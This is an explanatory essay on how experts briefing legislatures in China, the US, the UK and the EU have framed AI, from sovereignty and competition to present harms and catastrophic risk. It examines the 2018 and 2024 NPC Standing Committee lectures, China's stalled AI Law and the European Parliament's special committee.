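# How expert briefings to legislatures have framed AI, from sovereignty to catastrophic risk

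## How legislatures hear experts, and what a frame is

Legislatures learn about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly from outsiders. The technology now includes software that writes text and code, recognises faces, drives cars and carries out long tasks on a computer. Few members have worked with it, so they turn to researchers, company executives, officials and campaigners who have. Since 2018 such people have addressed lawmakers in China, the European Parliament, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some have described AI as an industry in which a country must not depend on foreign suppliers, some as a cause of fraud and discrimination, and some as a danger to human survival. Do these descriptions shape the law?

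There is some reason to expect that the way experts describe an issue affects the law. *How Are Politicians Informed*, a study by Ban, Park and You of 74,082 hearings in the US Congress between 1960 and 2018, cites earlier research in which disputes among witnesses over how to present an issue affected what Congress then did. But lawmakers also choose their experts, and a committee chair who already wants a certain bill can find a witness to recommend it. The witness's description would then match the law without having caused it. How much a briefing can prove therefore depends on how the expert came to speak, whether anyone present could disagree, and what outsiders can check afterwards.

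### The channels

China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), has almost 3,000 delegates and meets once a year for about ten days. For the rest of the year, a Standing Committee of 175 members acts in its place. The committee enacts the vast majority of national laws, according to *FAQs* (2025), a guide from NPC Observer, a website that tracks the Chinese legislature. After a session, committee members may hear a **special lecture**, in which one invited expert speaks on one subject. Nobody responds to the lecturer, and China has no opposition party that could nominate a second speaker.

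It is less clear who picks the lecturer. The NPC Standing Committee's list of work priorities for 2024, *全国人大常委会２０２４年度工作要点*, does not name anyone as responsible for the choice. It puts the lectures next to the study sessions of the committee's Communist Party group, under a heading about Xi Jinping's political thought. The chairman presides over at least some of the lectures. Li Zhanshu did so in 2018, when the committee was newly elected, and called for continued study of Party doctrine, according to China Daily's *Top legislator urges NPC Standing Committee members to improve competency via study*. The lectures resemble a class more than a debate. How much is on record depends on what the authorities release. According to The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* (2024), Chinese media gave little coverage to a lecture on AI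 in April 2024, but the full text appeared online.

The Standing Committee can turn what it hears into law, but it does not decide alone. By default it reviews a bill at three sessions, and the 51 bills that followed this process between 2018 and 2023 took about ten months on average. A small group of its leaders, the Council of Chairpersons, in effect sets the agenda. Under the 2024 priorities, the committee must turn the Party's positions into the will of the state through legal procedure and report major legislative questions to the Party's Central Committee. NPC Observer considers the committee unlikely to depart from the Party leadership's decisions, and counts only one bill, an amendment to the Highway Law, that failed in a final vote there.

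The Party leadership has its own lectures, and in October 2018 a Peking University professor spoke on AI to the Politburo, the small body at the top of the Party. In its introduction to the official account of that session, DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) cites the scholar Yiyi Lu's finding that such meetings also send signals to lower officials and build consensus among leaders. If the same holds for the legislature's Standing Committee, its lectures may serve as much to announce policy as to inform it.

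An American **hearing** is a committee meeting at which invited witnesses make statements and then answer members' questions. The committee's chair, who always belongs to the majority party, has the final say on the witness list. Staff often interview candidates first, so part of the selection leaves no public record. According to *House Committee Hearings* (2015), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, a committee sometimes tries to cover all reasonable points of view and sometimes invites only witnesses with particular ones.

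The minority party usually gets a witness too, often just one on a panel of three or four. That number is set by custom, but since the early 1970s a House rule has entitled the minority members of a committee to at least one day of witnesses they choose, if a majority of them ask before the hearing ends. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes the rule as a backstop for when the chair refuses the minority's requests, and lists a 2005 hearing on renewing the Patriot Act among the rare cases of its use. Even when the minority invokes the rule, the chair sets the date, and the committee's majority can rule testimony irrelevant. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations. Its Finance Committee goes further and lets every member choose witnesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026).

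Witnesses at a hearing can be contradicted by members or by each other. Members from both parties question each witness, for five minutes apiece in the House, and witnesses with different views often sit on one panel, where the chair can arrange the order so that one replies to another. The published record includes the oral exchange, the longer written statements and the answers that witnesses send in later. Publication can take a year or more, according to AI Analytics' *GovInfo Congressional Hearings*, a technical guide to the official archive. Any member who hears a witness may introduce a bill the next morning. Most bills never become law, which requires both chambers to pass the same text and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

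Britain's Parliament hears experts mainly through **inquiries**. A select committee, a cross-party group from the House of Commons or the House of Lords, chooses a subject and publishes a call for written evidence. Anybody may reply, so experts whom no politician would have thought to invite can get their arguments onto the record. With advice from its staff, the committee then selects witnesses to question in person, often from among those who wrote in. Critics can answer industry in the next submission or session. At the end, the committee publishes a report, generally agreed across party lines, along with the written evidence and transcripts of the oral sessions.

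A select committee can make recommendations but cannot pass laws. By convention, the government replies within about two months. Ministers control most of the time in the Commons, so in practice a recommendation needs their support to become a bill. The government's reply is useful for tracing influence because ministers have to state in writing which proposals they accept and which they refuse.

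Committees of the European Parliament also hold hearings, but the speakers are chosen jointly by the political groups' coordinators on the committee rather than by a single party. This tends to give each of the larger groups a speaker, so disagreement on the panel often follows disagreement among the groups. Readers can usually find a video recording and a programme, sometimes the speakers' papers, and less often a full transcript. For a subject that cuts across several committees, the Parliament may also set up a temporary special committee, as it did for AI in 2020. Such a committee hears experts over many months and writes a report. The whole Parliament votes on the report, and the resulting resolution is not legally binding.

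The Parliament has considerable power over legislation, but mostly after a proposal exists. Normally only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose legislation, though members of the Parliament may ask it to. Members can then rewrite the proposal article by article, and it becomes law only if they and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on the same text. An expert who speaks during that stage can change a clause, but before it can at most help put a subject on the agenda.

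All four legislatures also hear experts in **private briefings**, which are closed meetings between experts or campaigners and legislators. A campaign group, rather than the legislature, may request the meeting and choose the speakers. Whether anyone contradicts them depends on who else attends. There is no official transcript, so outsiders rely mostly on accounts from participants, who may have reasons to exaggerate how persuasive the meeting was. The evidence of influence is better when a legislator later quotes the briefing in public or signs a statement that repeats its request.

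### What a frame is

The most useful definition comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing* (1993), he defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more prominent, to promote a particular view of what is wrong and what to do about it. A full frame has four parts: a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. In Entman's example, American news in the cold war picked out certain civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors, and commended American support for the other side. A speech need not contain all four parts, and one sentence can contain several.

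Entman uses an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show why selection matters even if the facts stay the same. Their subjects chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of those who saw the choice in these words, 72 per cent took the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die under the second, only 22 per cent took the certain option.

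That result may not carry over to legislatures. Kahneman and Tversky changed only the wording, but an expert who briefs lawmakers usually also decides which facts they hear, which could make the effect stronger. Legislators, unlike the subjects of an experiment, also have a party line, staff and voters to answer to, which could make it weaker. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the audience.

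What a speaker leaves out can matter as much as what they include. In Entman's account, American politicians before the Gulf War of 1991 argued hard over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, but hardly anyone in the mainstream proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the dispute stayed within a single frame. Two witnesses at a hearing on AI can likewise disagree over whether subsidies or export controls will keep their country ahead, while neither asks whether being ahead is the right goal. A panel of opposing witnesses has an advantage over a single speaker, but it may still present only one frame.

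Six frames cover most of what experts have told legislatures about AI:

| Frame | The danger | The usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Dependence on foreign chips, models or platforms | Domestic capacity |
| Competition | A rival country gets ahead | Speed, investment, light rules |
| Opportunity | Bad rules forfeit growth, cures and productivity | Restraint in regulating, support for adoption |
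| Present harms | Injuries already happening, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) or lost privacy | Legal duties, bans on particular uses, a right to sue |
| Content security | False or ideologically unwelcome output that threatens public order and political stability | Control over what systems may produce |
| Catastrophic risk | Mass death or permanent loss of human control | Mandatory safety tests, limits on development, international agreement |

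### One fact under three frames

Suppose a country buys all its AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models, from one foreign company. Three experts speak to its parliament, and all of them have this fact right.

The first expert uses the sovereignty frame, in which the problem is that the supplier, or the government that regulates it, could cut the country off. The cause is that the country went decades without building its own chip industry, and the moral judgement is that a state should not need another state's permission to run its hospitals and its army. This expert asks for public money for domestic chip design and factories, and for rules that make ministries buy the resulting chips even while they are slower and more expensive than imports.

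The second expert worries that a neighbouring country has ordered twice as many chips from the same company. The expert blames slow planning permission, expensive electricity and cautious regulators, and argues that falling behind would fail the next generation. The proposed remedy is to buy more of the foreign chips quickly and remove whatever delays the data centres that will house them. Under this competition frame, dependence on foreign chips hardly counts as a problem, and the expert's advice would increase that dependence.

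For the third expert, the problem is that developers might use the chips to train systems that nobody can reliably control. The cause is competition that keeps developers from stopping to test, and the judgement is that no company has the right to gamble with everyone's lives. Under this catastrophic-risk frame, a single supplier is an advantage, because one company's sales records show where the chips have gone. The expert wants the governments of both supplier and buyer to license large purchases and cap the computing power that any developer may use for training. A new domestic factory, the first expert's main request, would make those rules harder to enforce.

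The sovereignty and competition frames are the easiest pair to confuse, because either can be used to call for a national chip industry and speakers often use both in the same speech. In the official account of the Politburo's 2018 session on AI, Xi Jinping presents AI as a way for China to gain the initiative in global technological competition, and also wants core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". When the Politburo returned to AI in 2025, again with one invited professor, Xi called for self-reliance, according to a translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

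One way to tell a sovereignty argument from a competition argument is to ask whether the complaint would remain if the rival disappeared. A country with no competitors can still fear that its supplier will cut it off, and a country that makes all its own chips can still fall behind a rival. Another test is whether buying more from abroad would count as progress. It can in a competition argument, but in a sovereignty argument it is at best temporary progress.

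### Four facts for each case

Comparing a lecture in Beijing with a hearing in Washington requires the same facts about each. The first is who spoke and for whom they worked. The second is the main frame. Most briefings mix several frames, and the main one is the frame that supports what the speaker asks for, so a passing mention of extinction in a speech about tax credits does not make catastrophe its main frame. The third is the remedy the speaker requested, in as much detail as the speaker gave, because a request to "regulate AI" could fit almost any law and so cannot show that the speaker influenced a particular one.

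The last is whether, by December 2026, the legislature had enacted the rule, passed it in only one chamber, introduced it without passing it, dropped it, or never drafted it. When the outcome matches the remedy, there is reason to look more closely at who wanted the law before the expert arrived. When it doesn't, timing still matters, since a bill introduced in the autumn of 2026 has had little chance to pass.

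## China: two lectures to the National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2018 and 2024

Two computer scientists have given the Standing Committee special lectures on AI, Tan Tieniu in October 2018 and Sun Ninghui in April 2024. Both worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation, and the full text of each lecture is public. Between the two lectures, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the United States stopped its companies from selling China their most advanced AI chips. Both men asked for legislation on AI, but by December 2026 China still had no AI Law.

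### Tan Tieniu, October 2018

Tan was a professor of computer vision, the technology behind face recognition, and helped manage state science as the Academy's deputy secretary-general. His text, which DigiChina published in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018), opens with Xi Jinping's statements on AI and the national AI plan of 2017. The Party had already decided that AI mattered, so Tan did not have to persuade his audience of that. He promised to show them what the technology really was.

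Tan told the committee that people who judge AI's effect on society fall into an "angel camp" and a "devil camp". The angel camp expects a fourth industrial revolution that will benefit manufacturing, transport, education and medicine. The devil camp considers AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and fears it could start a third world war. Tan sided with neither and called AI a double-edged sword. The only research he cited on the dangers was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in February 2018 by 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI. It is mainly about people using AI to hack, attack or spread propaganda, a much narrower worry than the devil camp's.

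Tan then listed beliefs about AI that he considered mistaken. Some people think AI is only machine learning, or that every gain for machine intelligence is a loss for human intelligence. Others believe that AI has reached the level of a five-year-old child and is about to overtake people completely, or that robots will rule the world within 30 years and enslave humans. He was equally critical of people who expect a robot to do anything on command and of promoters who exaggerate for profit. He thought all of this harms the development of AI, and that the solution is to teach officials, companies and the public what AI can do.

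Tan's case against the 30-year prediction rests on how little AI could do in 2018. Programs had beaten the best human Go players and matched professional stenographers at transcribing speech, but each did one task. General AI, which could learn and reason across many tasks as people do, was at its starting stage. Existing systems had IQ but no emotional intelligence, he said, and were weak at abstraction and reasoning. These limits give a reason to doubt the date, but not to think that people could control a general system once somebody built one. Yet Tan also called the move from specialised to general AI an inevitable trend. He listed "loss of control over security" among possible social problems, alongside lost privacy and a speculative bubble, but did not explain it.

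He gave much more detail on China's distance from the United States:

| Measure in Tan's lecture | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies, 2018 | 1,040 | 2,039 |
| AI professionals, early 2017 | over 50,000 | over 850,000 |
| High-quality papers in core AI fields | 248 | 1,325 |
| Authors of such papers | 2,267 | 4,804 |

Tan also cited an Oxford study that put China's overall AI capability at about half of America's, and a ranking of more than 100 AI chip companies with no Chinese firm in the top ten. China published the most AI papers but ranked 34th in how often they were cited. Some of these figures are weak evidence. The count of professionals, for instance, came from LinkedIn, which many Chinese engineers did not use. Tan also presented measures on which China led, such as patents and investment, and described the country's overall position as promising but with a considerable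 gap.

Tan argued that the gap mattered because of what had just happened to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In April 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying it, and ZTE had to stop most of its business until Washington lifted the ban in July. Tan told members that China should learn from having imported its core electronic components, high-end chips and basic software. He said it should build its own "independent and controllable" system for AI, from machine learning software to low-power chips, before the same weakness appeared there.

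That was one of Tan's eight proposals. He also asked for realistic goals, more basic research, and closer cooperation between the army, government, companies and universities. He wanted more trained people, cheap AI exports to poorer countries, new laws, and research on AI's social effects. He said that China lagged behind Europe and the United States on AI law, which could hold the industry back. He therefore called on the country to "vigorously strengthen legislative research" on AI, write laws, and set up an open and transparent system of supervision. He did not propose one overarching AI law or name any practice that a law should forbid.

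Most of these proposals fit the competition frame because they are meant to help China catch up with the United States and then lead. Tan closed by urging China to run at top speed and become an AI superpower. The passage on ZTE is a sovereignty argument.

### Sun Ninghui, April 2024

Sun Ninghui, a specialist in computer architecture at the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology, spoke on 26 April 2024, after the Standing Committee closed its ninth session. The legislature's website published his text on 30 April, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated part of it. A blog post, *Shaping Algorithmic Governance in an Era of "High Quality Development"* (2024), reproduces the whole Chinese text with a commentary.

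The first part is a history of computing, from the abacus through electronic computers and the internet to what Sun called intelligent computing. He said the advantage of large models, the systems behind ChatGPT, comes from their size. GPT-3, on which he said ChatGPT was built, had about 170 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and needed roughly ten thousand Nvidia chips. He told members that many models' abilities rise quickly once they pass a certain size, and that scientists do not understand why. He did not return to this point when he discussed the risks. He also covered jobs, citing a study in which accounting, sales and clerical work were among the most exposed occupations.

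Sun said that if models learned to reason, they could have the imagination of an Einstein and push science past the limits of human understanding. The next paragraph is the lecture's only one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which a note to the text defines as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence. Most of it is about consciousness. Sun described a bet between a philosopher and a neuroscientist over whether science would discover within 25 years how the brain produces consciousness. In 2023, six laboratories tested two leading theories and neither fully matched the results, so the philosopher won. Sun concluded that researchers are a long way from understanding intelligence and that it is hard to find the answer directly in the nervous system.

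The paragraph does not discuss what a system with more than human intelligence might do, and the lecture never mentions loss of control. Sun mentioned aligning models with human values, but as the last step in training a chatbot. Catastrophic risk was already a familiar subject in AI policy. Six months earlier, China had signed a declaration at an international summit in Britain that warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

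### False information and Western values

The risks that Sun did describe begin with false information online, in five scenarios:

- A digital double of a politician. During South Korea's presidential campaign, a company used 20 hours of recordings and more than 3,000 specially recorded sentences to build "AI Yoon", a copy of the candidate Yoon Suk-yeol. His campaign team wrote its lines.
- Forged videos of leaders, such as Richard Nixon announcing that the first moon landing had failed, or Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announcing surrender.
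- Fake news written to attract clicks. Sun put the number of sites producing it at 277 by the end of June 2023.
- Fraud with copied faces and voices. A company in Hong Kong lost 35 million dollars after a machine imitated an executive's voice.
- Indecent images, especially of public figures.

The last two already harm identifiable people, but Sun described the damage from nearly all five in terms of public order. He said that forged videos could disturb elections or set off sudden surges of public opinion, that fake news disrupts social order, and that pornographic videos of film stars have a bad influence on society. He did not discuss what the people in the videos suffer or whether they should be able to sue. For these problems, he proposed technology to detect forgeries.

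Sun then said that large models had four serious credibility problems. They present falsehoods as fact. They reflect Western values and so produce political bias and "erroneous" statements. Users can easily get them to produce harmful content. They also collect sensitive data, because OpenAI adds what people type into ChatGPT to its training material. Sun argued that the United States could use this data to obtain Chinese text that is not publicly available and gain "Chinese knowledge" that China itself might lack.

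The complaint about Western values is the clearest case of the content-security frame, because it could apply even to a perfectly accurate answer. The complaint about data belongs to the sovereignty frame. To address both, Sun asked for tools to supervise models and for trustworthy Chinese models. The Diplomat's commentator took the passage as a sign of how much Beijing cares about politically sensitive output, and warned that strict control of it could hold back Chinese innovation, a risk Sun did not mention.

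Sun added that technology would not be enough. He listed the rules that Chinese ministries had issued since 2021 on AI ethics, recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and pointed to America and to Europe, where the European Parliament had passed its AI Act six weeks before. He then made his one direct request to the legislature, to speed up China's own AI Law. He said China should make AI follow the common values of humanity, create favourable conditions for research, require disclosure and audits, settle who is responsible when a system causes harm, and promote fair international rules. These proposals were more specific than Tan's request in 2018, but Sun did not say which systems the duties would cover or who would enforce them.

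### Four dilemmas and three paths

About half of the lecture's policy argument concerns the United States. Sun told members that AI was at the centre of technological competition between the two countries, and that many of China's difficulties came from an American policy of suppression. He set out four "dilemmas":

| Dilemma | Sun's evidence |
|---|---|
| The United States leads and China follows | Gaps in top talent, basic algorithms, large models, training data and computing power, which he expected to last a long time |
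| China cannot buy the best chips or the means to make them | A US ban on sales of Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200; Huawei, Loongson, Cambricon, Sugon and Hygon on an American trade blacklist; Chinese mass production two to three generations behind, and the performance of core chips also two to three generations behind |
| China's software for AI chips is weak | Nearly 20,000 people developing Nvidia's CUDA, 20 times the staff of all Chinese AI chip companies; 550 CUDA toolkits, around a hundred times what Chinese companies offer; Nvidia spending of 5 billion dollars a year, dozens of times theirs |
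| Using AI in ordinary industries costs too much | Applications mostly in internet companies and some parts of defence, with expensive customisation for each new industry |

CUDA is the software that lets programmers run general calculations on Nvidia's chips. A company that has written its programs for CUDA cannot easily switch to another maker's chips, so a Chinese chip of equal speed would still struggle to find buyers. Sun partly blamed Chinese companies for this. He said each guards its own territory, so China has products at every level, from chips to applications, that do not work well together.

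The blacklisted companies Loongson, Cambricon and Sugon all grew out of the institute where Sun works. These ties gave him detailed knowledge of what the American measures had done, and gave his institute an interest in state support for Chinese chips. No one at a special lecture has the role of pointing out such interests.

He then described three paths for China's computing industry. Path A, which most Chinese internet companies were already following, is to stay compatible with CUDA and other American technology. He called this realistic, but expected the gap to persist or widen because the United States restricts the chips, Chinese developers are divided and good Chinese-language data is scarce. Path B is a closed Chinese system for fields such as the military, weather forecasting and the courts, with chips from older domestic factories and models trained on specialised data. China would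 control the whole system, but it would attract few partners at home and hardly any abroad.

Path C is an open system that Chinese companies would build with foreign partners on international standards. It would be based on RISC-V, a free set of basic processor instructions from the University of California, Berkeley. Companies would share data and general-purpose models and make their own cheap chips. Sun said China had mostly been a user of open-source technology in the internet age and should now become a main contributor and a leading force.

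His readers disagree about how the paths fit together. The blog post that reproduces the text treats them as successive steps, in which China catches up, then builds a closed system at home, then exports an open one. The Diplomat treats them as alternatives, with C as the one Sun prefers. The text supports The Diplomat's reading better, since Sun described companies already on A and B at the same time and gave serious drawbacks only for those two. His case for C is incomplete, though, because a free instruction set makes a chip easier to design but does not improve the factories, which he said were two to three generations behind.

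Sun also wanted the state to treat data, models and computing power as public infrastructure, as easy to use as water and electricity, because small and medium-sized firms could not afford them otherwise. He wanted China to use AI in manufacturing, starting with equipment and medicines. He argued that American investors preferred the quick profits of the virtual economy, and that manufacturing had fallen from 28 per cent of US output in 1950 to 11 per cent in 2021. His test of success was whether AI could cut a product's cost enough to make its market grow tenfold.

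### What changed between the lectures

Tan and Sun both presented China as a follower and measured it against the United States, much as American witnesses would later measure their own country against China. Both wanted technology that foreigners could not cut off, and hoped to offer it to the countries in China's Belt and Road programme. Both also warned about hype. Tan worried about local officials and investors who rushed into AI after a computer beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Sun accused Silicon Valley of hyping one thing after another since 2007, from virtual reality and the metaverse to large models.

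Sanctions were an example in Tan's 2018 lecture and the background to Sun's whole argument in 2024. Tan cited a ban on one company, which Washington had already lifted. Sun described restrictions on an entire class of chips, the equipment for making them and five leading Chinese firms, with no sign that they would be lifted. His main frame was sovereignty, because most of what he asked for would let China do without American permission.

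Sun's argument about content security was almost entirely new. Tan had mentioned political security only when he cited the *Malicious Use* report, and his worries about bias concerned discrimination. Sun could now object to ChatGPT, a foreign product that answers political questions in fluent Chinese. But he did not mention the devil camp or its fears, although far more capable systems were in use by 2024. In 2018 Tan had at least told the Standing Committee that some people feared AI more than nuclear weapons, though he thought many such fears misplaced.

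It is unclear whether the committee has heard a third lecture on AI. *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026) counts six lectures in 2025 but does not give their subjects. Zhao, the committee's chairman, also presided over a lecture on 6 November 2026, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) omits the topic. One 2026 lecture is known to have covered AI, but it took place at the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body that cannot pass laws. Wong Kam-fai, an engineering professor from Hong Kong, spoke on the "intelligent economy" and then took questions from the audience (CPPCC, 2026).

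### What happened to the AI Law

Sun was asking the legislature to speed up a project that the government had already announced. The State Council, China's cabinet, had included a draft AI Law in its legislative plan for 2023, among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee. That August, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a complete text of its own, which DigiChina published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). About two weeks after Sun's lecture, the State Council published its plan for 2024, which still included the government's draft.

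The State Council's plan for 2025 dropped it and made only a general promise to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, without naming a bill. Weeks earlier, on 25 April 2025, the Politburo had held its first study session on AI since October 2018, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. The official account, which CSET translated, covers Xi's speech at length but omits what Zheng recommended.

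Xi asked for some of the same things as Sun, including domestically made high-end chips and basic software. He also spoke of "unprecedented" risks and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies, which neither lecturer had proposed to the legislature. He told officials to speed up laws, regulations, technical rules and ethical standards, none of which required a comprehensive AI Law.

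The legislature passed its first provision on AI safety and development six months later, in an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that dealt mainly with penalties. After the Standing Committee first reviewed the amendment in September 2025, drafters added an article on AI in response to comments, as the legislature's spokesman, Wang Xiang, explained on 23 October in CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). The Standing Committee adopted the amendment on 28 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

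Wang described the article as a statement of principle. Under it, the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, builds infrastructure, improves ethical rules, monitors and assesses risks, and strengthens safety supervision. Tan and Sun had both asked for most of these measures. Wang's description did not include the duties Sun wanted in an AI Law, such as disclosure, audits and rules on who is responsible for harm. When Zhao reported on the amendment to the full congress in March 2026, he mentioned its effect on data security and personal information but not AI.

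In the same speech he set out the committee's programme for the coming year. The laws it would write included one against cross-border corruption, one on Antarctica and one on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors. The committee adopted all three on 6 November 2026, Xinhua reported. For AI, he promised only to "strengthen legislative research", which is almost word for word what Tan had requested in 2018.

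In new plans published on 11 May 2026, the State Council said it intended to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee's plan asked the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review if circumstances allowed, according to Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said that China would speed up a basic and comprehensive law on AI, as well as laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported his remarks, noted that China still had no national AI law. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published another proposed text in October.

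By December 2026, the Standing Committee had not received a bill. It had acted on one of Sun's smaller requests, for a Chinese role in international AI rules. In November, at the session where it passed the corruption law, it ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

### Why the law has not come

Geopolitechs suggested in 2024 that the legislature was cautious because China's priority was reviving the economy and restoring entrepreneurs' confidence. Later events are consistent with this. In 2025 the Standing Committee enacted a law to promote private business, and the wording in legislative plans changed from an "AI Law" to the "healthy development" of AI. But no official has given the economy as the reason, so this explanation remains an inference from timing.

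Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that China is deliberately writing narrow rules for urgent problems first and will combine them in one law when it has learned enough. He argued that AI's uses are so varied that a law covering all of them now would consist of empty principles, whereas court cases and local experiments can show what works. He said the right time for a single law depends on understanding how AI develops, understanding how industry uses it, and taking stock of the existing rules. He gave no threshold for any of these conditions, so it is hard to tell from his account whether the law is late. It is also unclear from his account why the government listed a draft in 2023 and 2024 and then removed it.

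Members of the legislature have not settled what kind of law they want. Xu Anbiao, who sits on the Standing Committee and on the special committee that reviews bills, told Global Times (2026) that the level and form of AI legislation still needed study. He said lawmakers worldwide face the problem of balancing regulation of the industry against support for it. He Jie, a member of the advisory conference, preferred to let local governments go first, as Shenzhen did in 2022 with a regulation to promote its AI industry.

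Li Shiliang, a lawyer and a deputy to the congress, argued against waiting. He told the newspaper that the current rules are scattered across different laws and ministry documents, each responding to one problem. No higher law sets out common principles or divides responsibility among the regulators. Even Zhi partly agreed. He wanted to move the rules on registering algorithms, transparency and safety assessment from ministry regulations into national law, which would give them more authority.

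Those ministry regulations may be the main reason the Standing Committee can wait. Since August 2023, they have required generative AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values", and regulators can act against companies that do not comply. This covers the fault Sun found in Western models, at least for those services. Chips and software, the subject of most of his lecture, depend more on money, factories and engineers than on a statute. His requests for audits, disclosure and rules on responsibility do need the legislature, but he gave them only one paragraph.

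## The European Parliament: rights, general-purpose models and technological sovereignty, 2020–2026

The European Parliament has passed a comprehensive AI law, something China is still discussing. Members questioned dozens of experts before passing it, but most of those experts were not speaking about the bill. Parliament held its longest series of AI hearings in a special committee that could not write law, while two other committees worked on what became the AI Act.

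### The special committee, 2020–2022

Members voted to create the special committee in June 2020, by 574 to 41 with 72 abstentions. The mandate, in the European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* (2020), begins with AI's future impact on the EU economy, including skills, employment, farming, defence and energy. The committee chose Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as its chair. It had held 30 hearings by March 2022, according to *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023), a study of how members talked about AI.

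The speakers at two panels on foreign policy and defence in March 2021 were varied. Mircea Geoană, NATO's deputy secretary-general, worried that Russia and China were developing technology with little regard for human rights or privacy. Gilman Louie, from a US government commission on AI and national security, said the commission had proposed a coalition of democracies on new technologies. Robin Kelly, a Democratic member of the US Congress, told members that AI misclassifies older people, women and people with darker skin most often, and that companies should not use innovation as a shield against all regulation. Elizabeth Minor, of the campaign group Article 36, wanted an international treaty banning some autonomous weapons.

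Human control came up mainly in discussions of weapons. Pieter Elands, who managed research on unmanned systems at the Dutch institute TNO, relied on the "orthogonality principle", the idea that a machine's abilities are separate from its goals. He concluded that people can set a machine's goals and legal limits and that it will stay within them. Writers on catastrophic risk start from nearly the same idea and conclude that a very capable machine could have terrible goals. Elands's conclusion depends on people being able to give a machine the goals they intend. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘The External Policy Dimensions of AI’* (2021), which records the panels, contains no challenge to his argument.

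The hearing on competitiveness later that month was closer to the committee's mandate. Tudorache warned that even countries in a strong position would lose it if they could not compete in digital technology, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial intelligence*. Experts told members that Europe had to catch up with American and Chinese investment, and that too much regulation would hurt small companies more than large ones. Some wanted an independent European infrastructure for data, algorithms and computing so that Europe could move beyond North American and Chinese services, a goal they called technological sovereignty.

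The same hearing covered discrimination caused by biased data and the role of workers when companies introduce AI. One argument was that Europe should support the development of facial recognition because other countries would otherwise build it without proper oversight. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI and Competitiveness’* (2021) lists these positions without attributing them, so readers cannot tell whether the call for light rules came from a company or a professor.

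The committee did not hold a hearing devoted to bias until November 2021. According to Chiappetta, members had not treated bias as a central topic at first and added the hearing partly because experts raised it. This is one of the few cases where speakers visibly changed what the committee did. BSA's *Virtual Event* (2021) lists four speakers on the first panel. Three came from outside industry: Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on biased face analysis; Michael O'Flaherty, the director of the EU's fundamental rights agency; and Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group. The fourth was Victoria Espinel, who heads BSA, a trade association for software companies.

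Members raised their own examples and questions. Pernando Barrena Arza, of the Left group, said that Austria had scored unemployed people by their job prospects and that the Netherlands had used algorithms to penalise suspected benefit fraud, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, asked whether a decision could be discriminatory if the system had used objective, well-structured data. Gilles Lebreton, from the French far right, asked whether AI could now create its own selection criteria.

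Chiappetta concludes from such questions that members understood AI poorly and that some thought it sentient. Lebreton's question is weak evidence for this, because a system that learns from data does work out its own criteria and doesn't need to be conscious to do so. Chiappetta also studied only two of the 30 hearings and acknowledges that party positions influenced what members asked.

### The report of May 2022

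The committee's final text was the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022). Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was its rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and negotiates it with the other groups. In committee, the centre-right, liberal, social democratic and Green members present all voted for it. The Left opposed it, and the conservative and far-right groups abstained.

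The report frames AI mainly in terms of competition. Its third paragraph and the first sentence of its conclusion describe how far Europe has fallen behind the United States and China. Members noted that only eight of the world's top 200 digital companies were based in the EU, and called their list of recommendations a roadmap for "becoming a global leader". Voss went furthest in his explanatory statement, writing that the EU met none of the preconditions for making full use of AI and that being a global power means being a leader in AI.

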